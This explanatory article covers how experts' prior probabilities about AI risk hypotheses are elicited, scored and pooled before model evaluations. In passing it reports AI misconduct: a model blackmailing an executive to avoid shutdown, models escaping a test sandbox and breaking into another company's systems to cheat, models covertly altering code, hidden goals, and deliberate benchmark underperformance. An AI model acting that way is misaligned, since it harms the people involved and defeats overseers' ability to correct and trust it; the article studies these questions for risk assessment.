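# Eliciting and Pooling Expert Prior Probabilities for AI Risk Hypotheses Before Evaluations

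## Why probabilities are set before a test

Eliciting a prior means asking someone, before an experiment, how probable they think a claim is, and recording the answer. In AI safety, the people asked are staff at the company that built the model and outsiders who check the company's work. The claim, or hypothesis, is a definite true-or-false statement about the model, such as "this model lets novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure" or "this model has a hidden goal that nobody intended". The experiment is an evaluation, a test meant to show whether the model has the ability or tendency in question. Pooling means combining several people's answers into one number by a stated rule.

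People disagree about whether setting probabilities before a test is worth the trouble. One argument for doing so is that when a test is weak, people's conclusions depend mostly on what they believed beforehand. If they didn't record those beliefs, readers can't tell how much the test contributed to the conclusions.

### What the tests look for

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or the organisations behind them. The evaluations discussed here look only for dangerous capabilities or misalignment.

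A capability is dangerous when it weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). A useful test therefore compares what a particular sort of person can do with and without the model, a difference researchers call uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to work through tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet, and the rest could also use the leading language models of the time. Four of the 77 people with the models finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Because only nine people finished in all, readers can easily interpret this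 apparently reassuring result to fit what they already thought.

A model is misaligned when its behaviour departs from what its developers or users intended. Researchers usually look for misalignment by placing a model in a staged scenario. The CSIS primer describes an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which a model inside a simulated firm read fictional emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues have since staged more scenarios, in which models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence downstream outcomes.

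A model can be dangerous without being misaligned, since an obedient model may help a malicious user do harm. A model can also be both, and CSIS treats an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 as an early case. Models in an internal OpenAI hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

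Building a test scenario is easier than working out what its results show. *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, quotes critics who found that many tests for scheming (a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) rely on anecdote and lack both hypotheses and control conditions. Experts can't assign a probability to a hypothesis until someone has stated it.

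### Who judges the results

The developer judges a model first and also decides whether to release it. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. The institute's experts also found a way around the model's safeguards in only six hours. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and it released the model even though the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that this leaves the public with only the company's word.

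Outside reviewers work with what the developer chooses to show them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) complain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that reviewers often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and is one of the most active reviewers. They worked from Anthropic's internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing.

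Heads of the leading AI companies have committed to widening access by hosting "embedded" assessors, who would have roughly the access of an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these assessors publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded assessor and will itself pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, which Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites as a reason for attention.

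Better access to data won't necessarily bring agreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to extensive non-public data, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Careful readers of the same evidence can disagree for many reasons, and the easiest to write down is that they started with different expectations.

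### Bayes' rule in odds form

A person's prior is the probability they give a hypothesis before seeing the result of an evaluation. Their posterior is the probability they should give it after taking the result into account. It matters whose prior it is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a theoretical work on how misaligned AI agents could bring about catastrophes, assigns the prior to the designer or a third party rather than the AI agent, because a prior built into the agent is part of what is being examined.

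A person updates a prior to a posterior using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for checking whether language models revise their beliefs rationally, lists these two probabilities separately as the "likelihood" and the "alternative likelihood". People tend to leave out the alternative likelihood when they argue informally, but a result that fits a hypothesis perfectly provides no evidence for it if the result fits the opposite just as well.

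The rule is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Then, for a hypothesis H and a result E:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = (P(H) / P(not-H)) × (P(E | H) / P(E | not-H))

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

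### A developer, a reviewer and a clean result

Suppose a developer gives a 1% probability to the hypothesis that a new model has a hidden danger, and an outside reviewer gives it 20%. They run a test, and the result is clean. Both accept that a harmless model would produce a clean result with probability 0.95 and a false alarm with probability 0.05. To update their estimates, they still need the probability that a dangerous model would also produce a clean result.

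A sensitive test might produce the observed result with probability 0.30 if the hypothesis is true and 0.95 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.30/0.95, or about 0.316. Multiplying the developer's prior odds of 0.01/0.99 (about 0.0101) by this ratio gives odds of 0.0032, or a probability of about 0.3%. The reviewer's prior odds of 0.25 become 0.079, or a probability of about 7.3%.

An insensitive test might give a dangerous model a clean result with probability 0.90. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947, so a clean result barely changes either probability. The developer ends at about 0.9% and the reviewer at about 19%. For an alarm, the same calculation gives a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.05 = 14 for the sensitive test and 0.10/0.05 = 2 for the insensitive one.

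| | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 1% | 20% |
| Clean result, sensitive test | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| Clean result, insensitive test | 0.9% | 19% |
| Alarm, sensitive test | 12% | 78% |
| Alarm, insensitive test | 2% | 33% |

After the clean result on the insensitive test, the developer can truthfully announce that the model passed and that the chance of danger is below 1%. But the chance was already 1% before the test, and the pass lowered it by about a twentieth of a percentage point. A reader who sees only the announcement will attribute the low probability to the test, when it came almost entirely from the prior. This is the main reason to record the prior first, and it applies even if everyone involved is honest. Experiments would have to determine whether recording the prior also makes people more honest.

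A test result multiplies both people's odds by the same likelihood ratio, so the reviewer's odds stay about 25 times the developer's whatever the result. A good test can still shrink the gap in percentage points, here from 19 to 7, and that is usually the gap that matters for a decision. Repeating a test also helps, but slowly if the test is poor. Three clean results from the sensitive test would bring the reviewer's probability below 1%, while the insensitive test would need sixty. Each of those sixty would have to be independent of the others, which would be hard to achieve because the tests may all share one blind spot.

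Much depends on a test's sensitivity, which has to be estimated. One way is to plant a dangerous behaviour in a model and see whether auditors find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, that the models do not disclose when asked directly. They found that success in uncovering the behaviours varied greatly with the training method. A single figure like 0.30 is therefore hard to justify, because nobody knows which of the planted cases, if any, a naturally occurring danger would resemble.

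Real risk reports already contain most of these parts, but in words rather than numbers. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) opens its case about Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, with a claim headed "Prior expectations". It cites the record of earlier models, the incentives in training, and how hard Anthropic's researchers have found it to produce a coherently misaligned model on purpose. It concludes that any model trained in the company's current way is "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous goals. It then presents the test results and argues that the model could hardly have hidden such goals from the test. The August edition again argues from past models and training as well as from the alignment assessment, using grades such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Readers could take "relatively unlikely" to mean either 1% or 20%, and the table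 shows how much the resulting conclusions differ.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a companion document on the same model, which makes the same claims in the same order. METR accepted the claim about prior expectations, with minor reservations, and the overall conclusion that the risk was very low. Its "primary disagreement" was with the sensitivity of the tests, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while it lasts. METR marked as "Uncertain" the claim that the model could not have hidden its goals. It also noted that Anthropic had never indicated how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would be compatible with dangerous goals, so in effect the likelihood ratio was missing one of its two terms.

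This disagreement differs from the one in the worked example, where both sides agreed about the test. If the developer there believed the test was sensitive and the reviewer believed it was insensitive, a clean result would leave the developer at 0.3% and the reviewer at 19%, and the ratio between their odds would grow from 25 to about 74. To show where the wider gap came from, both sides would have to write down their likelihoods as well as their priors.

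### Three questions to ask an expert

An expert can give a probability for a test result, a hypothesis, or a later harm, and can easily confuse them. In its February report, Anthropic makes a separate statement about each. Its assessment found no evidence of "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning goals that a model would pursue consistently across many situations and that could lead it to commit catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic calls the chance that the model has such goals "very low" and the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". Unlike the statement about goals, the statement about sabotage risk also accounts for monitoring and security measures that would make sabotage harder, and for misbehaviour that appears only in particular situations and does not require a lasting goal.

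How much a test can settle depends on the hypothesis. A large enough trial of whether novices do better with a model comes close to settling the hypothesis itself. A clean result in a test for a hidden goal settles much less, because both a harmless model and a model that hides its goal well would be expected to produce one. Estimating harm from a test result takes even more inference. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies on experts to estimate each parameter in a model of how harm comes about, at different levels of AI capability, because a direct formula from capability to risk was not feasible.

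Of the three, only the forecast of a test result is sure to be checked soon. The laboratory trial had its count after eight weeks. Whether a model has hidden goals can remain unknown for as long as people use it. METR admitted that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Claude Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. One year without harm is almost no evidence of whether a one-in-a-thousand forecast of harm was right.

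Forecasting test results well is weak evidence of having good priors about danger. In the example, the developer should expect a clean result from the sensitive test with probability 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%, and the reviewer with probability 82%. For the insensitive test, the figures are 95% and 94%. The two differ twentyfold about the danger but make nearly the same prediction about the insensitive test, so a clean result there does almost nothing to show who was right.

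People disagree about what to do with the 1% and the 20%. One position is to pool them by a stated rule, so that whoever must decide about the model has a single probability to act on. A rival position is to publish each person's prior and posterior side by side, because the size of their disagreement is information that a combined figure would hide. The most sceptical position is to use no probabilities and argue from evidence and safeguards in words, because numbers for dangers with no track record are more precise than anyone's knowledge can justify.

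## How experts are asked for probabilities

Pooling two people's priors, or publishing them side by side, only makes sense if both people answered the same question with the same evidence. A 1% and a 20% might reflect a real disagreement about a model, but they might also come from different readings of the word "danger", or from one person having read an incident report that the other never saw. An elicitation is a structured procedure for removing these accidental differences before anyone settles on a number. Nuclear engineers have relied on elicitations for decades, and since 2025 several groups have tried them on AI risks.

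### The steps of an elicitation

The organisers of an elicitation first define the hypothesis precisely. "This model helps novices in virology" is too vague, because one expert may picture undergraduates with a week and another hobbyists with a year. The organisers have to specify who the novices are, how long they have, what help they could get without the model, which version of the model they use and how large an improvement counts. They also have to state what observation would settle the claim.

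In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, use a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) to ask experts about hacking risks. They rank the tasks by difficulty, then ask experts to suppose that one particular task is the hardest a model can solve more than nine times in ten. The experts estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. They repeat the exercise for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. In effect, they make a conditional forecast for each possible test result, so an estimate is already available when someone tests a real model.

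*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling. The participants thought that meaningful estimates require people who know both the field where the harm could occur and the current state of AI, and that such people are rare. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, are a possible substitute, but the participants doubted that general forecasting skill would carry over to questions such as how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack. Developers can also ask their own staff, as Anthropic has done, but employees have a stake in the answer.

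The organisers next send everyone the same briefing, with base rates, past incidents and results from earlier models. If they want a prior, the briefing has to leave out any results from the evaluation in question. An employee of the developer who has seen early results from the test can only give a posterior, and the organisers should label it as one.

Each expert then answers alone and writes down their reasons. Working alone keeps a senior or talkative colleague from influencing the others' estimates, and the written reasons help the organisers notice when someone has misread the question.

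Finally, the experts see one another's numbers and reasons, discuss them, and answer again. Some of the disagreement usually turns out to be about definitions and disappears, but the rest may not change at all. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters argued for four months about threats to humanity. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views. Organisers should keep the first answers as well as the revised ones because, when a panel does converge, comparing them shows how far each person moved. The written reasons give some idea of whether each person was persuaded by an argument or just conformed.

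### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

The oldest of the standard procedures is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. The experts answer in rounds and don't know who gave which answer. After each round, a facilitator circulates a summary of the numbers and arguments, and the experts revise until their answers settle. Anonymity keeps the experts' rank from influencing the discussion, but the process is slow. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study takes three to four months and that each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. An assessment of five American nuclear plants involved several hundred experts over multiple years.

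In the Sheffield framework, SHELF, a trained facilitator works with a small group of experts. Each expert privately gives a plausible range for an unknown quantity, then divides it into parts they consider equally likely. The facilitator turns these judgements into probability curves, and the group discusses why the curves differ. The group then agrees on a single curve, which is meant to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, though no expert has to adopt it as their own opinion. Because the group combines opinions through discussion instead of a formula, it can discount weak reasons, but the result is hard for an outsider to reproduce.

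In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts answer privately, discuss their answers openly, and then revise them privately. The organisers combine the revised answers, usually by taking the mean, so the experts don't need to reach a consensus.

| | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| How experts exchange views | Anonymous written summaries | A meeting with a facilitator | Open discussion after private answers |
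| What ends the process | Answers settle, or the planned rounds run out | The group agrees on one curve | Each expert revises once, in private |
| Final result | A summary of the last round | The agreed curve | A combination of the revised answers |

IDEA is also known for its four-step question, in which experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes first discourages experts from starting with a best guess and adding a little on either side. Letting them state their own confidence also helps. In experiments, people who judged how likely a given range was to contain the truth were less overconfident than people who had to produce a 90% range, who made it much too narrow.

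Suppose an expert gives a range of 4% to 30%, with a best guess of 10%, and is 60% confident in that range. A colleague is 90% confident in theirs, so the two ranges aren't directly comparable. The organisers can rescale both to a common level, say 80%. For the first expert, they multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which widens the range to between 2% and about 37%.

### Why the spread matters as well as the mean

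Two experts with the same best guess can react very differently to the same test. Suppose each estimates how often a model would complete a dangerous task over many runs. Statisticians often describe a belief about such a rate with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Its mean is a/(a + b), and a person who holds it behaves roughly as if they had already seen a successes and b failures.

A tentative expert with a Beta(1, 9) prior and a firm expert with a Beta(10, 90) prior both have a mean of 10%. But the tentative expert's central 90% range runs from about 0.6% to 28%, while the firm expert's runs from about 6% to 15%.

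The developer now runs the task 50 times and the model never succeeds. To update, each expert adds the new successes to a and the new failures to b:

Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + successes, b + failures)

The tentative expert moves to Beta(1, 59), with a mean of 1/60, or about 1.7%. The firm expert moves to Beta(10, 140), with a mean of 10/150, or about 6.7%. Both started with the same mean, saw the same result and followed the same rule, but their updated means differ by a factor of four. Someone who had recorded only the means would probably attribute the difference to one expert's stubbornness.

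The spread also affects how likely each expert should have thought this result was before the test. The tentative expert should have given a run of 50 failures a probability of 9/59, or about 15%, and the firm expert about 1.4%. The result is therefore some evidence against the firm expert's view of the model, which can't be seen from the two 10% estimates alone.

An expert's range means something different when the hypothesis is a single true-or-false claim, such as "this model has a hidden goal". The odds form of Bayes' rule then needs only one prior probability. An expert who answers "between 1% and 30%" is describing how much their estimate might move with more thought or evidence. That range is worth recording, but it can't go into the Beta calculation because there is no rate to be uncertain about. For hidden goals, it is more useful to ask for a range on the likelihoods, especially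 the chance that a dangerous model would pass the test.

### Linking many estimates together

SaferAI's researchers use IDEA to fill in a network of estimates. They split the risk from a type of attack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They then break the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a computer network and running malicious code there. The experts estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded, so multiplying these probabilities gives the overall chance of success. If an attacker has several independent routes to the same end, the chance that at least one works is one minus the product of their chances of failing.

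Small changes in the probability of each step can greatly change the probability that the whole attack succeeds. If an attack has five steps with an 80% chance each, it succeeds about 33% of the time. If an AI model raises the chance to 90% at every step, it succeeds about 59% of the time. An expert asked to estimate the overall effect directly could easily miss this. Errors compound in the same way. If the true chance is 80% at each step and a panel estimates 90%, its overall estimate will be about 26 points too high.

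The experts practice calibration with exercises, and superforecasters question their reasoning during the discussion. The same people make all the estimates for a given network, which can take up to a month of part-time work. The researchers fit a Beta distribution (or a related one, for quantities such as money) to each answer, then run a simulation that repeatedly draws values from these distributions. For each draw, they pick one expert at random and use only that person's answers. This preserves the correlation between an expert's answers, since someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others. The method amounts to a linear pool with equal weights, and the final distribution still reflects the experts' disagreement.

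The SaferAI team has applied the method to AI-assisted cybercrime. According to Jackson and colleagues, that study found uplift across the types of attack it covered, sometimes because models made attackers more capable and sometimes because models sped up attacks or let less skilled people take part. There is little evidence yet that the estimated sizes of the uplift are right. The researchers hope to register predictions before future uplift trials, which would be a much better check than agreement among experts.

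They also point out that their calculation takes a model's benchmark score at face value, a weakness that matters a great deal for misalignment. If the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, or if the model deliberately underperformed, every estimate that depends on the score is too low. They expect that the probability of this, if added to the network, would outweigh every other number in it.

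Participants at the 2026 workshop argued that when the data are this thin, extra detail in a risk model can create a false sense of accuracy. The number of pairs of parameters that might be correlated grows quickly, from ten in a network with five parameters to 45 in one with ten. Most risk models treat all the parameters as independent, even though an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Some participants preferred simpler models that aim only for the right order of magnitude.

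### A Delphi study of 272 experts

The largest recent elicitation on AI risk covers whole categories of harm rather than a single model. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous reasons for them, and could change their answers. In total, 214 experts completed all three rounds.

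For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who expected moderate harm with a small chance of disaster could therefore express both. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or less tangible damage on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts answered once assuming that organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

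The panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming organisations carry on as they are. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, both fell to 12%, and the average for every risk was still at least 5%.

Much of this depends on the definition. A $100 billion loss is large but far short of a threat to civilisation, and one expert may have had money in mind while another was thinking of deaths. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss belongs to no level. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths have produced probabilities between 0.01% and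 0.35% by 2030. Comparing those with the 21.5% is of very little use for judging who is more worried.

Experts can interpret the same question differently. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, but the scale described only harm to people and institutions. Some experts rated harm to the AI systems and others rated harm to humans, and the researchers left the results out of their main charts.

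Adding up the 18 figures would also be a mistake. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If the risks all tended to occur together, it could be barely higher than the largest single figure. The researchers didn't ask the experts for this probability, and they warn readers not to infer it.

The panel was not a random sample either. Some of the experts had volunteered through a public form, and each rated only the risks they felt qualified to judge, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. People who choose to specialise in a danger may be more worried about it than equally informed people who don't. The study is a valuable record of what such specialists believe, but it is of limited use as a prior for a particular model because none of its 24 questions is about one.

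### Language models as panellists

Human experts are expensive, and language models might be able to take their place. Lorenz and Fritz ran a Delphi procedure with panels of five simulated experts, each the same language model with a different professional profile, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Another instance of the model acted as mediator and summarised the arguments between rounds.

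Most risk questions have no observable answer, so the researchers first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They hid an AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from other agents' scores. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points on three benchmarks, compared with 12 to 20 points from guessing the other agents' average score. The panels lost most of their accuracy when the researchers concealed the names of the agents and benchmarks, so they were using prior knowledge of the agents and not just patterns in the scores.

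They then repeated an earlier study in which two panels of human experts had estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with a model's help. The panel simulated with GPT-5.1 differed from one of the human panels by 5 points on average, and the panel simulated with Claude differed from the same human panel by about 13. The two human panels differed from each other by nearly 17 points, so a simulated panel can agree closely with one group of experts and still be wrong.

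Another comparison revealed a badly worded question. In a study of ransomware, the experts' briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The human experts took the question to be about the size of a payment when a victim pays. Most of the simulated experts started by multiplying the two figures, which gives $165,000 per successful attack. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's panel came within 6% of the human median. They could trace the mistake because every simulated expert had written down its reasoning, and they could fix it by rerunning the panel, which is rarely possible with people.

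Simulated panels are much less reliable at estimating their own uncertainty. On the benchmark questions, their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On the ransomware questions, discussion reduced the average difference between profiles from 2.4 points to 0.5, while the difference between the underlying models stayed above 4. Five profiles on one model are therefore much closer to one opinion than to five. Anyone using such a panel to set a prior would do better to compare several models and keep the first-round answers. The human experts in the ransomware study also converged, although they seldom cited the panel's average as a reason.

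Participants in the 2026 workshop objected that asking a model for the prior is circular if the hypothesis is that its family of models can't be trusted. Better accuracy would not remove this objection. A more capable model might also recognise the question's purpose and shade its answer. The participants thought that policymakers might not accept even good estimates from models. Jackson and colleagues conclude that simulated experts are worth developing, but alongside human experts and with much more validation.

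### Wording and anchors

People's probabilities also depend on how the question is put. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed AI experts about when machines would reach various milestones. Some questions took the form "by what year is there a 50% chance?" and others "how likely is it within 25 years?". Both forms describe the same probability curve, so a consistent person would give matching answers, but the experts' answers didn't match on any of the prediction questions. The researchers averaged the two versions, which is reasonable but leaves it unclear which one was closer to what the experts believed.

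A far larger effect appeared in a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament on threats to humanity. The tournament, held in 2022, involved 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's original report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), also describes the survey, which covered 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median probability of 5% that humanity would be extinct by 2100, and 2% that AI would be the cause.

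In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the researchers asked for odds instead. Respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" after reading ten examples, which ranged from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction, which is 750,000 times smaller than 5%, and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

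This looks like anchoring, in which people shift their answers towards a number they have just seen or have in mind. But the researchers changed both the answer format and the examples. Percentages encourage people to stay between 1 and 99, which may have raised the first answers, and the examples about lightning strikes and future presidents may have lowered the second ones. A cleaner experiment would change only the format while giving everyone the same examples, then change only the examples while keeping the format the same.

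The question format might affect experts' answers much less, since many of them had views about extinction before anyone asked, and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. The survey didn't test either group. Even a small part of the effect would matter for AI evaluations, where a developer and a reviewer may disagree about whether a probability is 1% or 0.1%. A simple precaution is to ask for the same probability as a percentage and as odds, some time apart. If the answers differ by a factor of a hundred, the expert has no settled belief.

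Briefings contain anchors too, because experts usually see a starting figure before they estimate how much AI changes it. SaferAI's researchers tested whether such figures would mislead a cybersecurity expert. They gave him twelve of their own probabilities to review, having secretly falsified three and the reasoning behind them, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging and the test is worth copying, but it involved one person in a field he knew well. A reviewer judging the probability of a hidden goal has much less experience to draw on.

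### Rewarding honest answers

Experts may answer even a clear question dishonestly. A developer's employee may prefer to give a low probability, and a critic a high one. Forecasting tournaments address this by paying for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people their best expected score when they report what they believe.

The best known is the Brier score. If someone gives an event probability p, their penalty is (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't. Suppose their true belief is q. Their expected penalty is then

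q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p = q. Not every sensible-looking formula works. If the penalty were the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome, the expected penalty would be q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, and anyone who believed an event was less than 50% likely would do best by answering 0%.

In the earlier example, the developer should put the probability that the sensitive test sounds an alarm at about 6%, and the reviewer should put it at about 18%. If the test doesn't sound an alarm, the Brier penalty is about 0.003 for the developer and 0.032 for the reviewer. If it does, the penalties are about 0.89 and 0.67. One result proves little, but over many tests the better forecaster would have the lower average penalty.

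The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. Someone who gives an event 1% gets almost the same penalty as someone who gives it 0.1%, whether or not it happens. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the person gave to what actually happened, is also proper and separates the two more. If the event occurs, the 1% forecast scores about −4.6 and the 0.1% forecast about −6.9. Because such events are rare, it may still take thousands of forecasts to tell the two people apart.

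All of this depends on eventually learning the outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for extreme risks because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Hypotheses about an AI's hidden goals have the same problems. Two proposed methods are meant to reward honest answers even when the truth is unknown.

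Dražen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method, in 2004. Each person answers a question and predicts how many of the others will give each answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of a panel answer "yes" when asked whether a model has a hidden goal, and the panel's average prediction for "yes" (strictly, the geometric mean) was 20%. "Yes" then scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about +0.41. If the average prediction for "no" was 80%, "no" scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. People also score higher for predicting the others' answers well.

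This scheme rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who suspects a hidden goal will usually expect more people to share that suspicion than the rest of the panel does. They will therefore think "yes" is the answer most likely to be surprisingly common, and a sceptic can reason the same way about "no". Prelec's proof assumes a large group whose members start from shared background beliefs. A panel of five reviewers is too small to meet the first assumption, and the second fails where the developer and the reviewers start from different beliefs.

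Reciprocal scoring is simpler. The organisers form two groups of skilled forecasters and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If the forecasters believe that the other group is careful and well informed, their best guess at its answer is their own honest estimate. The method works with small groups and with questions that will never resolve. But a reviewer who privately believes the probability is 20%, and knows that everyone else in the field believes it is 1%, will earn more by answering 1%. Organisers can reduce this problem by also asking for the reviewer's own probability, but they have no way to reward that answer. Under either scheme, nobody loses points for an error that the whole panel shares.

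## The case for pooling experts' priors into one

Suppose the developer and the outside reviewer understand an elicitation question the same way and answer it honestly, but still give probabilities of 1% and 20%. Advocates of pooling think these answers still need to be combined, because whoever decides whether to release the model cannot act on two probabilities at once.

### Why a decision needs one number

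Suppose a company loses 1 unit if it delays a release and 20 units if it releases a dangerous model. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected loss from releasing it is 20p, which is less than the loss from delay only when p is below 5%. The developer's prior of 1% favours release and the reviewer's prior of 20% favours delay, but the company has to choose one.

A manager who reads both figures and releases the model has combined them, perhaps unintentionally. If the combination is a weighted average, releasing the model makes sense only if the reviewer's opinion gets less than about 21% of the weight, since 0.79 × 1% + 0.21 × 20% is about 5%. Nobody can object to that weight if it isn't written down. A written rule may be a bad one, but outsiders can criticise it, and the manager can't adjust it after seeing which answer is convenient. Pennock and Wellman (2013),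 in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, call decisions about how to combine beliefs "almost unavoidable". Even a modeller who consults a single expert has to decide whether to correct for that expert's likely biases.

Pooling doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, distinguish a consensus, which every member of a group takes on as their own belief, from a compromise, which members adopt only when they act for the group. A release decision needs only a compromise, so a reviewer who gives the hypothesis a 20% probability can keep that view and state it publicly.

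There is also an argument from accuracy. Researchers on forecasting agree that a combination of several predictions typically beats the individual ones, according to Satopää, in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, though they don't agree on how to combine them. Part of the advantage is plain arithmetic. Under the Brier score,

average penalty of the members = penalty of their average + variance of their forecasts

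If the model turns out to be harmless, the developer's penalty is 0.0001 and the reviewer's is 0.04, for an average of 0.020. The penalty for their mean forecast of 10.5% is 0.011. If the model turns out to be dangerous, their penalties average 0.810 and the mean forecast's is 0.801. Using the mean forecast therefore lowers the average penalty by 0.009 in both cases, and the reduction grows as their forecasts move further apart.

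The guarantee is only that the average beats a member picked at random. The best member may still do far better, as the developer does here if the model is harmless. Averaging is worthwhile when nobody knows beforehand who the best member is, but it doesn't correct a mistake that everyone makes.

### Two ways to average

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities:

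p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. With equal weights, 1% and 20% give 10.5%.

The logarithmic pool takes the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities that the experts give each possibility, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a yes-or-no hypothesis, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds:

o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

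The developer's odds are 0.0101 and the reviewer's are 0.25. The square root of their product gives pooled odds of 0.0503, or a probability of 4.8%. The company with the 5% threshold would therefore delay under the linear pool and release under the logarithmic one. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) warn in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, a survey of the field, that different rules can give very different results and that no rule is universally accepted.

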